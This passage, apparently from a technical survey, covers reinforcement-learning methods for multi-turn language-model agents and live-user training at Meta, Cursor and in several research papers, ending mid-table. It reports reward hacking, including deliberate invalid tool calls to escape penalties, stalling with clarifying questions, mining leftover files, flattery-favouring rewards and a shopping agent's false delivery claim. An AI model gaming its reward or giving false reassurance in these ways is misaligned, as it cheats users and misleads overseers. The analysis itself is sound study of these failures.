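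To run KTO repeatedly, a team releases the model, collects ratings of its replies, trains the model on them and releases the updated version. This requires neither a reward model nor a second reply to each message. But easy requests get more thumbs-up, and KTO can't correct for this as GRPO and DPO do by comparing attempts at the same request.

| Method | Feedback for each update | Networks besides the policy and reference model | Main attraction | Main drawback |
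|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A score for each conversation | Value network, usually a reward model | Can estimate the value of each turn | Memory, and errors in the value network |
| GRPO | Scores for several attempts at one task | Usually a reward model | No value network | Many conversations per task, equal credit for every turn |
| Online DPO | A better and a worse attempt at one task | A reward model or judge to rank them | Tolerates older data | Discards the middle attempts and the size of the gap |
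| Iterated KTO | Single replies marked good or bad | None | Uses thumbs directly | Confuses easy requests with good replies |

### Leaving out the environment's tokens

A conversation transcript contains the agent's words, the customer's messages and the output of tools, but only the agent's tokens should count in the loss. The agent's weights don't affect the environment's terms, so those terms drop out of the policy gradient, just as they cancel in the KL penalty.

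Training software doesn't automatically exclude from the loss any text the agent didn't write, because a language model can assign a probability to any text, including a list of flights from a database. If a conversation scored well and the loss covered that list, training would make the agent more likely to write those flights and prices itself, which would teach it to invent search results.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, uses a mask that is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for tokens from its tools. The tool output stays in the context, so the agent can still read it, but the mask excludes it from both the loss and the probability ratio. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends building the mask piece by piece during the conversation and stopping the program if the mask and the text differ in length or if no agent tokens remain.

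The rule applies to the reinforcement-learning update, but not necessarily to the supervised training before it. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared command-line agents that had first learned to imitate either the commands alone or the commands together with the terminal's output. The agents trained on both did better after GRPO. This may be partly because training on commands alone had left the model worse at predicting the terminal's responses than it was at the start. Predicting what a command will do is useful to an agent, and learning it from recorded output doesn't involve rewarding the agent for that output.

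### Dividing the score among turns

Basic GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage. Suppose one of the conversations that scored 5 began with a good question about the customer's arrival time, then went wrong when the agent booked a flight without mentioning the fee. The question and the booking both get an advantage of −0.82. Over many conversations, the question should get a higher average advantage than the booking because it will appear more often in good ones, but a long conversation has many turns and the signal for each is weak.

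Rewarding each turn only for its own result avoids the delay but undervalues questions that pay off later, and it made training collapse in UserRL. A value network allows a compromise by predicting the final score after each turn. Suppose it predicts 6 at the start, 7 after the question and 5 after the booking, and the final score is 5. The question raised the prediction by 1 and the booking lowered it by 2. PPO commonly uses generalised advantage estimation, which adds later changes to each turn's own change, multiplying them by a factor λ for every turn of distance. With λ at 0, the question gets +1 and the booking −2. With λ at 1, the question gets 1 − 2 = −1, which is the final score minus the prediction before the question. Lowering λ ties credit more closely to individual turns, but makes it depend more on the value network's predictions and less on what actually happened.

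Group comparison can also work within a conversation. A method called GiGPO finds moments when several attempts reached the same state and compares what the agent did next. This suits a shopping site, where attempts often pass through the same page, but it suits customer conversations less well because two of them rarely reach the same wording.

Training can also assign credit to individual tokens within an action. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) tested this on household chores, online shopping and simple science tasks. Removing the part of its method that concentrates credit on certain tokens made almost no difference on the chores but lowered performance by 1.6 and 2.1 percentage points on the other two. Shuffling the credit between actions lowered performance by 4.0 points on the science tasks, so crediting the right action seems to matter more there than crediting the right token. All three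 environments have programmed rewards.

A language model can also assign credit in hindsight. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), a second model reads what happened after an action and writes advice about it. The method then compares the action's probability with and without the advice in the agent's prompt. If the advice makes the action less likely, the action gets a negative advantage. On a small puzzle with a key and a door, where the researchers could calculate the true advantages, the method needed about a hundredth as many samples as averaging over repeated attempts. On four tasks in the BabyAI grid world, it eventually performed about as well as conventional online reinforcement learning, with far less experience. The agent chose from short lists of actions in these experiments, so they don't show how well the method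 would judge free-form replies to a customer.

### Multi-turn Preference Optimization

All these schemes need a score for the conversation, and a single score can't represent every pattern of preference. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the score with a direct comparison. In its method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the agent holds two conversations from the same starting point and a judge decides which final state is better. For a dialogue, the final state is the complete conversation, so the judge can take into account what each question led to.

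The judge's choices train a preference model, which reads two conversations together and estimates the probability that the first is better. It can represent cyclic preferences, which a Bradley-Terry model can't, and it may also be more accurate. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of model, both trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same data. The preference model chose correctly on 94.8% of reasoning pairs and the Bradley-Terry model on 87.8%, but they were within two points of each other on chat and safety.

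Without a score to maximise, training needs another goal. MTPO looks for the policy

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′),

which does as well as possible against whichever rival is worst for it. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither player in a game can gain by switching strategy. Because both players face the same judge, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival.

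The three travellers from earlier, whose majority preferences form a cycle, are an example. An agent that always offers the flexible itinerary loses to one that always offers the fast one in two thirds of comparisons. An agent that picks each of the three itineraries a third of the time wins exactly half of comparisons against any rival, so that is the equilibrium. This guarantees that no rival beats the agent more than half the time, but it does little for the travellers, who would be better served by an agent that asked what they wanted.

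In practice MTPO also charges each policy for drifting from a reference model μ, with a coefficient α. It then needs to know how a single reply affects the final comparison. For this it defines a preference-based Q-function:

Q(x, y) = E[ P(final state preferred to π′) − α · (drift from μ over this and later turns) ].

Here x is the conversation so far and y is the agent's next reply. After giving y, the agent follows its own policy π to the end of the conversation. Q is the probability that the judge will prefer the full conversation to one by the rival policy π′, minus the penalty for drift. The rival's conversation starts from the first turn, not from x. If the agent has already annoyed a customer, an apology may be the best next reply, but its Q can still be low because the judge would usually prefer a conversation in which the customer was never annoyed.

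MTPO uses the current policy as its own rival, so the agent keeps trying to beat itself. In each state, the update is

π_(t+1)(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) · π_t(y | x)^(1 − αη) · exp(η · Q(x, y)).

The first factor pulls the new policy towards the reference model, the second keeps it close to the current policy π_t, and the third gives more weight to replies that lead to preferred conversations. The learning rate η sets the step size, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

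For example, an agent might ask about the arrival time with probability 40% and offer a flight straight away with probability 60%, while the reference model gives each action 50%. If asking has a Q of 0.62 and offering has a Q of 0.42, with η = 1 and α = 0.1, the pull towards the reference model alone would raise the probability of asking from 40% to 41%. Including the difference in Q would raise it to 46%. The next round would recalculate Q, because the agent's rival now asks more often too.

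Shani and colleagues prove that with a suitable schedule for η the policy converges to the equilibrium, with the remaining KL divergence bounded by a term proportional to 1/t. The proof assumes exact values of Q and a policy with a separate entry for every state. Their language-model version approximates Q with a value network that outputs one number per turn. It also drops the term that keeps the policy close to its previous version, relying on the reference model for stability instead.

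In a variant called MTPO-τ, a blend of the current policy and the reference model generates the conversations. As a policy becomes more deterministic, the two conversations it generates for comparison can end up nearly identical, so it learns little from comparing them. Shani and colleagues suggest that the blend helps by keeping the two conversations different.

### Education Dialogue and Car Dealer

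To test the method, Shani and colleagues built Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. The teacher isn't told whether the student learns best from discussion, lectures or hands-on work. Gemini Ultra, a Google language model, wrote the original dialogues, and the researchers trained smaller models on them to play both parts. Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences, using a short description of good teaching that included clear explanations and encouragement to ask questions.

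The single-turn RLHF teacher learned from comparisons of two replies at the same point in a conversation. The judge was told to consider how each reply would affect the whole conversation. The multi-turn RLHF teacher learned from whole conversations but used a Bradley-Terry reward. The table gives the share of 1,000 comparisons in which Gemini Ultra preferred MTPO-τ.

| MTPO-τ compared with | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
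|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The 95.1% figure is slightly uncertain, because the reverse entry in the paper's results implies 93.1%. The margin is large either way, but it reflects two changes, judging conversations instead of individual replies and using preferences directly instead of a reward. Multi-turn RLHF makes only the first change. It beat single-turn RLHF in 54.8% of comparisons with the smaller model and 82.0% with the larger one. So for the smaller model, most of the advantage came from replacing the reward with direct preferences.

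No people took part in the experiment, and the same language model supplied the training preferences and judged the finished teachers. Shani and colleagues say their aim was to match that model's preferences rather than a human rater's. When another model, Flan-T5 XL, was the judge, MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF in 58.8% of comparisons. The size of the improvement depends on the judge, and real students might rank the teachers differently again.

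In the second test, Car Dealer, the reward is the price at which the agent sells a car to a simulated customer. The researchers turned prices into preferences using the Bradley-Terry formula. Trained on these preferences, plain MTPO averaged 58.6 and RLHF 53.2, with margins of 0.3. An agent trained directly on the price reached 58.4. MTPO's lead over RLHF is a little surprising, since the preferences followed exactly the model that RLHF assumes. It suggests that a preference model may stay accurate on new behaviour for longer than a reward model does. The result doesn't show that the agent served the customer well, since the customer presumably wanted a lower price.

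MTPO's results are now mainly of historical interest. Its models were small even for 2024, and its preference model could become outdated as the agent changed, because it learned from data collected in advance. The idea of comparing finished conversations has lasted better, and later work uses such comparisons to train a reward for each turn.

### Process rewards learned during training

A process reward scores the steps along the way and not just the result. Asking people to label every step is expensive, and a process reward model trained once may misjudge actions that the agent learns later. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train the process reward model alongside the agent, using only judgements of whole trajectories. Each round of their method, OPRL, has four steps:

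1. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program or a judge model scores the attempts.
2. The scores divide the attempts into better and worse ones, which form pairs.
3. A second language model, the process reward model, trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. The agent's latest policy serves as the reference model.
4. The process reward model scores every action in the attempts, and the agent updates on a mixture of these scores and the overall results.

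The reward for an action is

r(a_t) = β · log[ π_φ(a_t | history) / π_old(a_t | history) ],

where π_φ is the process reward model and π_old is the policy that produced the action. Training on the pairs makes π_φ favour actions that are typical of better attempts. If it gives a question twice the probability that the agent did, then with β at 0.05 the question earns 0.035. An action that it considers half as likely earns −0.035.

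OPRL puts these rewards on a common scale by subtracting the mean over all turns in the group and dividing by the standard deviation. It then adds the result, the step advantage, to the advantage of the whole trajectory. In the conversation that scored 8, every turn starts with the trajectory advantage of 1.63. A clumsy turn with a step advantage of −1.2 would end up with 0.43, and a good one with +0.8 would get 2.43. In a conversation that scored 5, a good question with a step advantage of +1.2 would get 0.38, so training would encourage it even though the conversation went badly.

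On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model bought the right item in 21.5% of tasks before training. Training raised this to 80.1% with GRPO, 84.1% with GiGPO and 86.5% with OPRL. The last two are close, given that results varied by about three or four points between runs. In this test, OPRL was built on RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. RLOO alone reached 77.4%. OPRL matched RLOO's best score in roughly half the training steps, and its agents needed fewer actions per task.

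Further experiments, with one run per version, compared ways of adding the step rewards. Success was 76.6% without step rewards, 81.3% when the researchers added them to the final reward before computing advantages, and 82.0% when they rewarded individual tokens. OPRL's method, which rewards whole turns and adds the two advantages, reached 89.1%. This fits the evidence that a turn is a useful unit of credit.

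The results most relevant to preferences come from SOTOPIA, where two characters with private goals talk to each other and no program can check the outcome. GPT-4o rated how well the agent met its goal, from 0 to 10. In difficult scenarios, a Qwen agent talking to a copy of itself scored 7.11 with OPRL and 6.97 with GRPO, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. A Llama agent talking to GPT-4o scored 7.16 with OPRL and 6.68 with GRPO. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues describe them as 14% and 48%. The second is probably a real improvement in GPT-4o's ratings, but no people judged the conversations.

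The theory behind OPRL is also weaker for conversations than for shopping. Liu and colleagues prove that the step rewards add up to the trajectory's true value, apart from a constant, if the process reward model is trained perfectly and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. But the rewards depend only on the probabilities of the agent's own actions. If a customer in a good mood gives a high rating to the same replies that annoy another customer, no division of credit among the agent's turns can account for the difference.

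### What the agent learns over many turns

Training can improve an agent's results over whole trajectories without improving every action. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the next actions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a copy trained with GRPO in identical situations. The two environments were FrozenLake, a grid game in which the researchers could calculate the value of every move, and a programming task with tests for each attempt.

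Training mainly taught the agent to recover from mistakes. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in programming, but after the researchers inserted a mistake, those rates rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. Starting from those mistakes, it succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake games, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model, and in 38.5% of programming tasks, compared with 22.9%. When the researchers allowed fewer turns, the trained model lost much of its advantage, and on some tasks it did worse than the untrained model.

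Rewarding only the final result gives an agent little reason to be careful early on if it can repair most errors during training. This can be a problem for a booking agent, which can redo a search for the wrong date but may not be able to recover a ticket it cancels by mistake.

Process rewards helped in FrozenLake, where exact values were available. On a set of tool-use tasks without exact values, neither PPO's value network nor GiGPO did better than GRPO when few turns were allowed. Zhu and colleagues had more success with the simpler change of varying the number of turns allowed during training. This improved results at every limit they tried and reduced the decline in single actions.

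Their rewards came from programs, so it is unclear whether agents trained on human preferences show the same pattern. A developer can check by replaying the moments just before an irreversible action, such as a payment or cancellation, and comparing what the agent does before and after training.

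## Training on live users

A company whose agent already has users can train it on their conversations instead of simulating users. These users bring real tasks and react to the mistakes the agent makes, but they also suffer the consequences when a flawed reward makes the agent worse.

### The deployment cycle

In live training, each round of the loop can lead to a release. A company serves one version of its agent and logs the conversations, along with reactions such as ratings, complaints and edits to the agent's work. It converts the reactions into rewards, either directly or through a reward model, and uses them to train a new version. It then tests the new version on fixed tasks to check for regressions, meaning things the old version did better. If the new version passes, the company gives it to a random share of users in an A/B test. If that also goes well, the company releases it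 to everyone and starts logging again.

GitHub applies checks of this kind to the edit suggestions in Copilot, its coding assistant. It trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests each new model offline, with its own staff, and in online A/B tests.

The length of the cycle varies widely. Meta released new versions of its chat characters every three to six weeks, while the coding company Cursor has released new versions of its agent as often as every five hours. A shorter cycle keeps the training data closer to the current policy. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that daily reinforcement learning from users' clicks raised the click-through rate on suggested searches in a ten-day A/B test on the shopping site Taobao. However, few reactions to a conversation are as quick and unambiguous as a click.

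### Fifteen versions at Meta

Nie and colleagues describe CharacterFlywheel, a project that produced the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed between August 2024 and March 2025.

For each new version, the team filtered the logged conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and limited each character to 3% of the sample. Trained annotators then chose the more engaging of two replies, either in a logged conversation or in their own chat with the character. The team trained the main reward model on these choices. They built the new version from Llama 3.1 70B using supervised fine-tuning, a small amount of DPO for urgent safety and style fixes, and online reinforcement learning.

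The reinforcement-learning stage used fixed conversation openings and trained the model only on the next reply. The model generated replies during training, but no user answered them. Users saw the new behaviour only after release, and their conversations then supplied the openings for the following version. This explains why taking openings from conversations with the latest version raised engagement depth by 10.6% in the A/B test described earlier.

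The team first looked for difficult openings by picking those where the model's replies scored lowest. Longer conversations scored lower whatever their quality, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. The team then switched to openings where the scores of several replies varied most, which also gives GRPO clearer differences to learn from.

Each A/B test lasted a week and usually gave the old and new versions 10% of traffic each. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which users took part. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who took part. The table shows the changes with their approximate 95% margins. The last two columns show how often the reward model rated the new version's replies above the old version's, first on conversations from the public and then on internal ones.

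| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
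| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight deployed versions improved both breadth and depth. Only six did according to their own figures, because breadth fell slightly in version 8 and depth fell in version 12. In four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were larger than the margin of error. This is still a strong record for a live product, and the randomised tests make it much better evidence than rising usage alone would be.

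However, the tests compare whole releases, and some releases contained more than a newly trained model. Version 9 let users ask characters for images, and version 10 let characters send images unprompted. Nie and colleagues credit the first feature with a 1.7% gain in breadth, and the second, together with other improvements, with a 2.1% gain. These are the two versions' full breadth gains, so training on preferences may have contributed little to either.

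One A/B test compared GRPO with online DPO, using two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same data. The GRPO model achieved 1.52% more breadth. Nie and colleagues suggest that GRPO benefits from using the scores of all the replies. They give no margin of error for this test, and the margins for breadth in the table range from 0.4 to 2.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

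### Reward models that expire within a month

The September reward model described earlier, which did little better than guessing on later conversations, was typical. The October model matched annotators' choices on 72.1% of October's logged pairs but only 55.7% of November's. The November model matched them on 72.5% of November's pairs and 61.9% of December's. On the following month's pairs from live chats with annotators, the two models scored 51.0% and 54.6%.

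Adding new data restored performance with little loss on earlier data. The December model still scored 74.2% on the September pairs. A team that releases every month therefore needs new human comparisons every month, but it can keep the old ones.

Disagreement between annotators also keeps these accuracies low. In a separate experiment, three people judged each pair. When the researchers tested a reward model against one randomly chosen label per pair, training raised its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three people agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. A single label per pair was good enough for training, but testing on such labels made the improvement look much smaller.

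### The failure of version 12

Version 12, released in November 2024, looked like the team's best model according to the reward model, which scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic. But in the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

The low win rate on internal traffic, 43.7%, had been a warning. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations from which the reward model's training data came. A second reward model, which takes both replies as input together, also failed to detect the problem and preferred version 12 in 66.8% of comparisons on user traffic.

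The team then decided that a new version should win no more than 65% of the reward model's comparisons, and ideally about 60%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest breadth gain. Version 11 had also exceeded the limit and done well. The gap between the two kinds of traffic is a more convincing warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. However, the evidence for this sign comes from a single failure, and only the A/B test showed that users liked version 12 less.

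### Why Meta kept user reactions out of the reward

An earlier Meta project had trained an assistant directly on predicted "Love" reactions, and the assistant learned to say goodbye too often. Nie and colleagues trained similar models to predict whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but decided not to use them as rewards in reinforcement learning. They had found four biases:

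- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and wait for the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-up come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so the predictor favours flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can do well by recognising the activity instead of judging the reply.
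- Users who enjoyed the earlier turns are more likely to react well, so the predictor responds to the mood of the conversation more than to the latest reply.

GRPO should cancel part of the last two biases, because the replies it compares all continue the same conversation. It can't cancel the first two, which favour one reply over another. An agent could still raise its score by steering a conversation towards romance.

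The team instead used the predictors to help rank candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning. This limits the predictors' influence, because they can only select from replies that existing models produce.

Bad habits came from earlier turns in the conversation as well as from a flawed reward. In one experiment, the researchers deleted all emojis before the reward model scored a reply, so emojis could not earn any reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of the earlier turns. The team then also began to clean the conversation openings.

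### Engagement and benefit

Engagement was the target at every stage. Annotators chose the more engaging reply, and the A/B tests measured how often and how much people used the characters. People may return to a character because they enjoy its company, or because they are lonely and find it hard to stop. Breadth and depth rise equally in both cases, and a week-long test is too short to detect dependence that grows slowly.

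For a booking agent, greater depth may only mean that bookings take longer. Nie and colleagues do report one improvement that is closer to a benefit, because people who create a character presumably want it to follow their instructions. The share of replies that broke those instructions, as judged by a language model, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

### From code suggestions to a coding agent

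Programmers leave clearer evidence of what they want than people chatting for fun, because they keep or delete what the model writes. Cursor, an editor with built-in language models, has used this evidence in two products. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor is now called Grok Build.

The first product, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its training with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

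0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

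The second product, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Their system collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. If tests find no significant regressions, the new version goes live. Each cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the policy being trained. Even with such fresh data, the reward is noisy, so training needs large batches.

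In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The company gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would have fallen to about 9.7%. The first two measures probably resemble the reward, so they are better evidence that training increased the reward than that programmers ended up with better software.

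### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. Attempting the task has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call removes the example from training and avoids the penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and treating them as negative.

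The other loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and Composer began to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave it a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the editing rate was stable, though Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

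The same incentive had been useful in Tab, where a score of zero for doing nothing trained the model to stay silent when it had no good suggestion, as intended. But a programmer who gives Composer a task wants it done, and a way to score zero lets Composer avoid the work. Similarly, a booking agent with no penalty for unfinished bookings could learn to keep asking about seat preferences whenever a request looked difficult.

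### Whether real users limit reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives an agent more to exploit, because any step between data collection and the reward can contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a cheating agent gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work are less likely to accept the cheating. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the agent, and each hack reveals a flaw in the training system that can be fixed.

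The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and both loopholes existed because it did not. Users' annoyance helps only if it reaches the training data or someone looks for it. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken tool calls, which should have counted against the agent. The company credits its monitoring, not complaints, with catching the problem with clarifying questions.

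Monitoring can catch cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature of a program. In one, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found and diagnosed both tricks with automated monitoring tools, without involving users.

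Training on real work has the clear advantage of removing the difference between training and use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains that a model can sometimes detect a fake environment and then tries tricks to raise its reward. Version 12 at Meta also supports training on real users, since an A/B test with them exposed a failure that two reward models had missed. The test measured behaviour that was not itself the reward.

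Users can also reinforce a reward hack that they enjoy, as they did when they gave hearts to the goodbyes from Meta's model. They can't react to harm that they haven't discovered. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may take months to surface. A customer may thank a booking agent and learn at the airport that the ticket is for the wrong day. Real users are a useful check on reward hacking only when the company also tracks outcomes that are not part of the reward, and does so for long enough.

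### A score and a correction from the next message

A single numerical reward gives little information about what the agent should have done. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts two signals from what follows an action, such as a user's message or a tool's output. Its main application is OpenClaw, a personal agent that works on the user's own computer. The agent stays in use while the system trains it, so users never wait for an update.

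The first signal is a score. A judge model reads the action and what followed, then votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. "Thanks, looks good" should earn +1, and a repeated request −1. The second signal is a correction. If the user writes "you should have told me the fee first", the judge condenses this into a hint, such as "state the fee before booking". The system then calculates the log ratio of each likely token's probability with and without the hint, much as the earlier method did with users' complaints, but limits it to between −C and C because a few extreme differences can destabilise training. For example, if the hint raises the probability of a token that begins a sentence about the fee from 5% to 60%, the log ratio is ln 12, or about 2.5, which a C of 1 reduces to 1.

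Only some messages contain a usable correction, so the method adds a loss based on corrections to a loss based on scores, which covers every scored turn. Cursor used similar hints for Composer 2.5. When the agent called a tool that did not exist, Cursor used a reminder listing the available tools to identify which tokens to make less likely at that turn.

In the tests of the personal agent, Qwen3-32B simulated all the users. It played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who gave the agent tasks based on school mathematics problems. The student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, the teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The researchers counted the sessions needed before the agent's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row, without the user stating it. The agent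 was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | One agent shared by all three users | A separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score and correction | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Correction only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories, no training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories, no training) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly helped, and the quality of the hints mattered too. The standard method picks the hint that least changes the agent's list of most likely tokens. In a test with a larger agent, picking hints at random instead raised the average from about 12.5 sessions to 16.1, no better than using scores alone.

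When each user had their own agent, training had no real advantage over storing notes about their preferences. Training did better only when the three users shared one agent, which could then learn from all their sessions. But when users share an agent, one person's feedback changes it for everyone, which is a larger problem among thousands of users with conflicting tastes.

The simulated preferences were also simple enough for a program to detect, while real ones are usually vaguer. Pleasing a user is not always good for other people. The student's teacher, for example, might well object to the student's preference. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) extracts similar signals from professional developers' replies to a coding assistant. To deal with unfair complaints, its judge labels separately whether a reaction was negative and whether it was reasonable.

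### Learning from shopping logs

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair of signals from real customers in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*. Their method, LOFA, uses logs from Jingyan, a shopping agent on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model first on 6,303 sessions that ended in a purchase, then on 7,437 turns in which the customer's next message or action revealed a problem.

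In the first stage, the model ranks products found by the site's search tool, and GRPO rewards it for placing the one the customer bought near the top. With a single correct product, the reward is

1 / log₂(rank + 1).

The reward is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, and 0 for anything below tenth. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. In the second stage, a copy of the model receives what the customer did next, along with another model's explanation of what went wrong. The agent learns to match the probabilities this copy assigns to each token. Training skips turns where the customer changed the subject or gave up on the task.

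| Agent | Purchased product ranked first | Purchased product in top ten | Customer's problem resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Next messages only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then next messages | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

The two signals improved different things. Purchases taught the model what people buy, while next messages taught it to deal with their objections.

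No customer spoke to the trained agent, despite the word "online" in the paper's title. The agent generated new replies during training, but the purchases and complaints were responses to an older agent, and the tests used held-out logs. A purchase also partly reflects what the older agent showed the customer, since customers can buy only what they find. An A/B test might give a different result.

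The last column relies on DeepSeek-V3.2, which also identified the feedback used in training. One of the paper's examples suggests this judge is too generous. A customer asked for outfits that could arrive the same day, and the original agent listed several that would arrive the next day. The trained agent recommended what appear to be two of the same outfits and described them as meeting the same-day requirement. The judge counted the problem as resolved. If the delivery dates had not changed, the agent had learned to give false reassurance.

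### One piece of feedback per task

Real users won't score the repeated attempts that GRPO needs. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, therefore let the agent practise privately after the user has judged one result. Their method is called Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE):

1. The system saves a copy of the files before the agent starts, and the agent completes the task once for the user.
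2. The user gives a score and a written comment.
3. The agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies of the saved files.
4. A frozen copy of the original model writes a rubric based on the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback. It then scores each private attempt three times, and the median becomes the reward.
5. GRPO compares the seven private attempts and updates the agent.

The user's score shapes the rubric but is left out of the comparison, because the model tends to give higher scores. If the model scored 0.2 too high, private attempts that deserved 0.5 on average would receive 0.7. A first attempt that the user fairly scored at 0.6 would then look worse than average, and training would discourage it.

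Tan and colleagues also work out when the extra attempts are worthwhile. Apart from an error shared by all attempts, suppose each score is wrong by at most ε. Choosing the attempt with the highest score is sure to beat a single attempt, on average, if

E[quality of the best attempt] − E[quality of one attempt] > 2ε.

With errors of up to 0.05, the best of the seven attempts must be more than 0.10 better than a typical one. More attempts make a gap that large more likely, but they don't help if the judge can't tell good work from bad.

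The researchers built a test called DEAL, with one stream of 1,800 AI-research tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks, such as analysing spreadsheets and producing a workbook. A language model with a hidden rubric played the user. The table compares SRE with REINFORCE++, which learns only from the single attempt the user scored. Both started from Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model. The gain is the average improvement over the untrained agent during the stream, in points out of 100. The final score comes from 200 new tasks of each kind.

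| Method | Research: gain | Research: final score | Office: gain | Office: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
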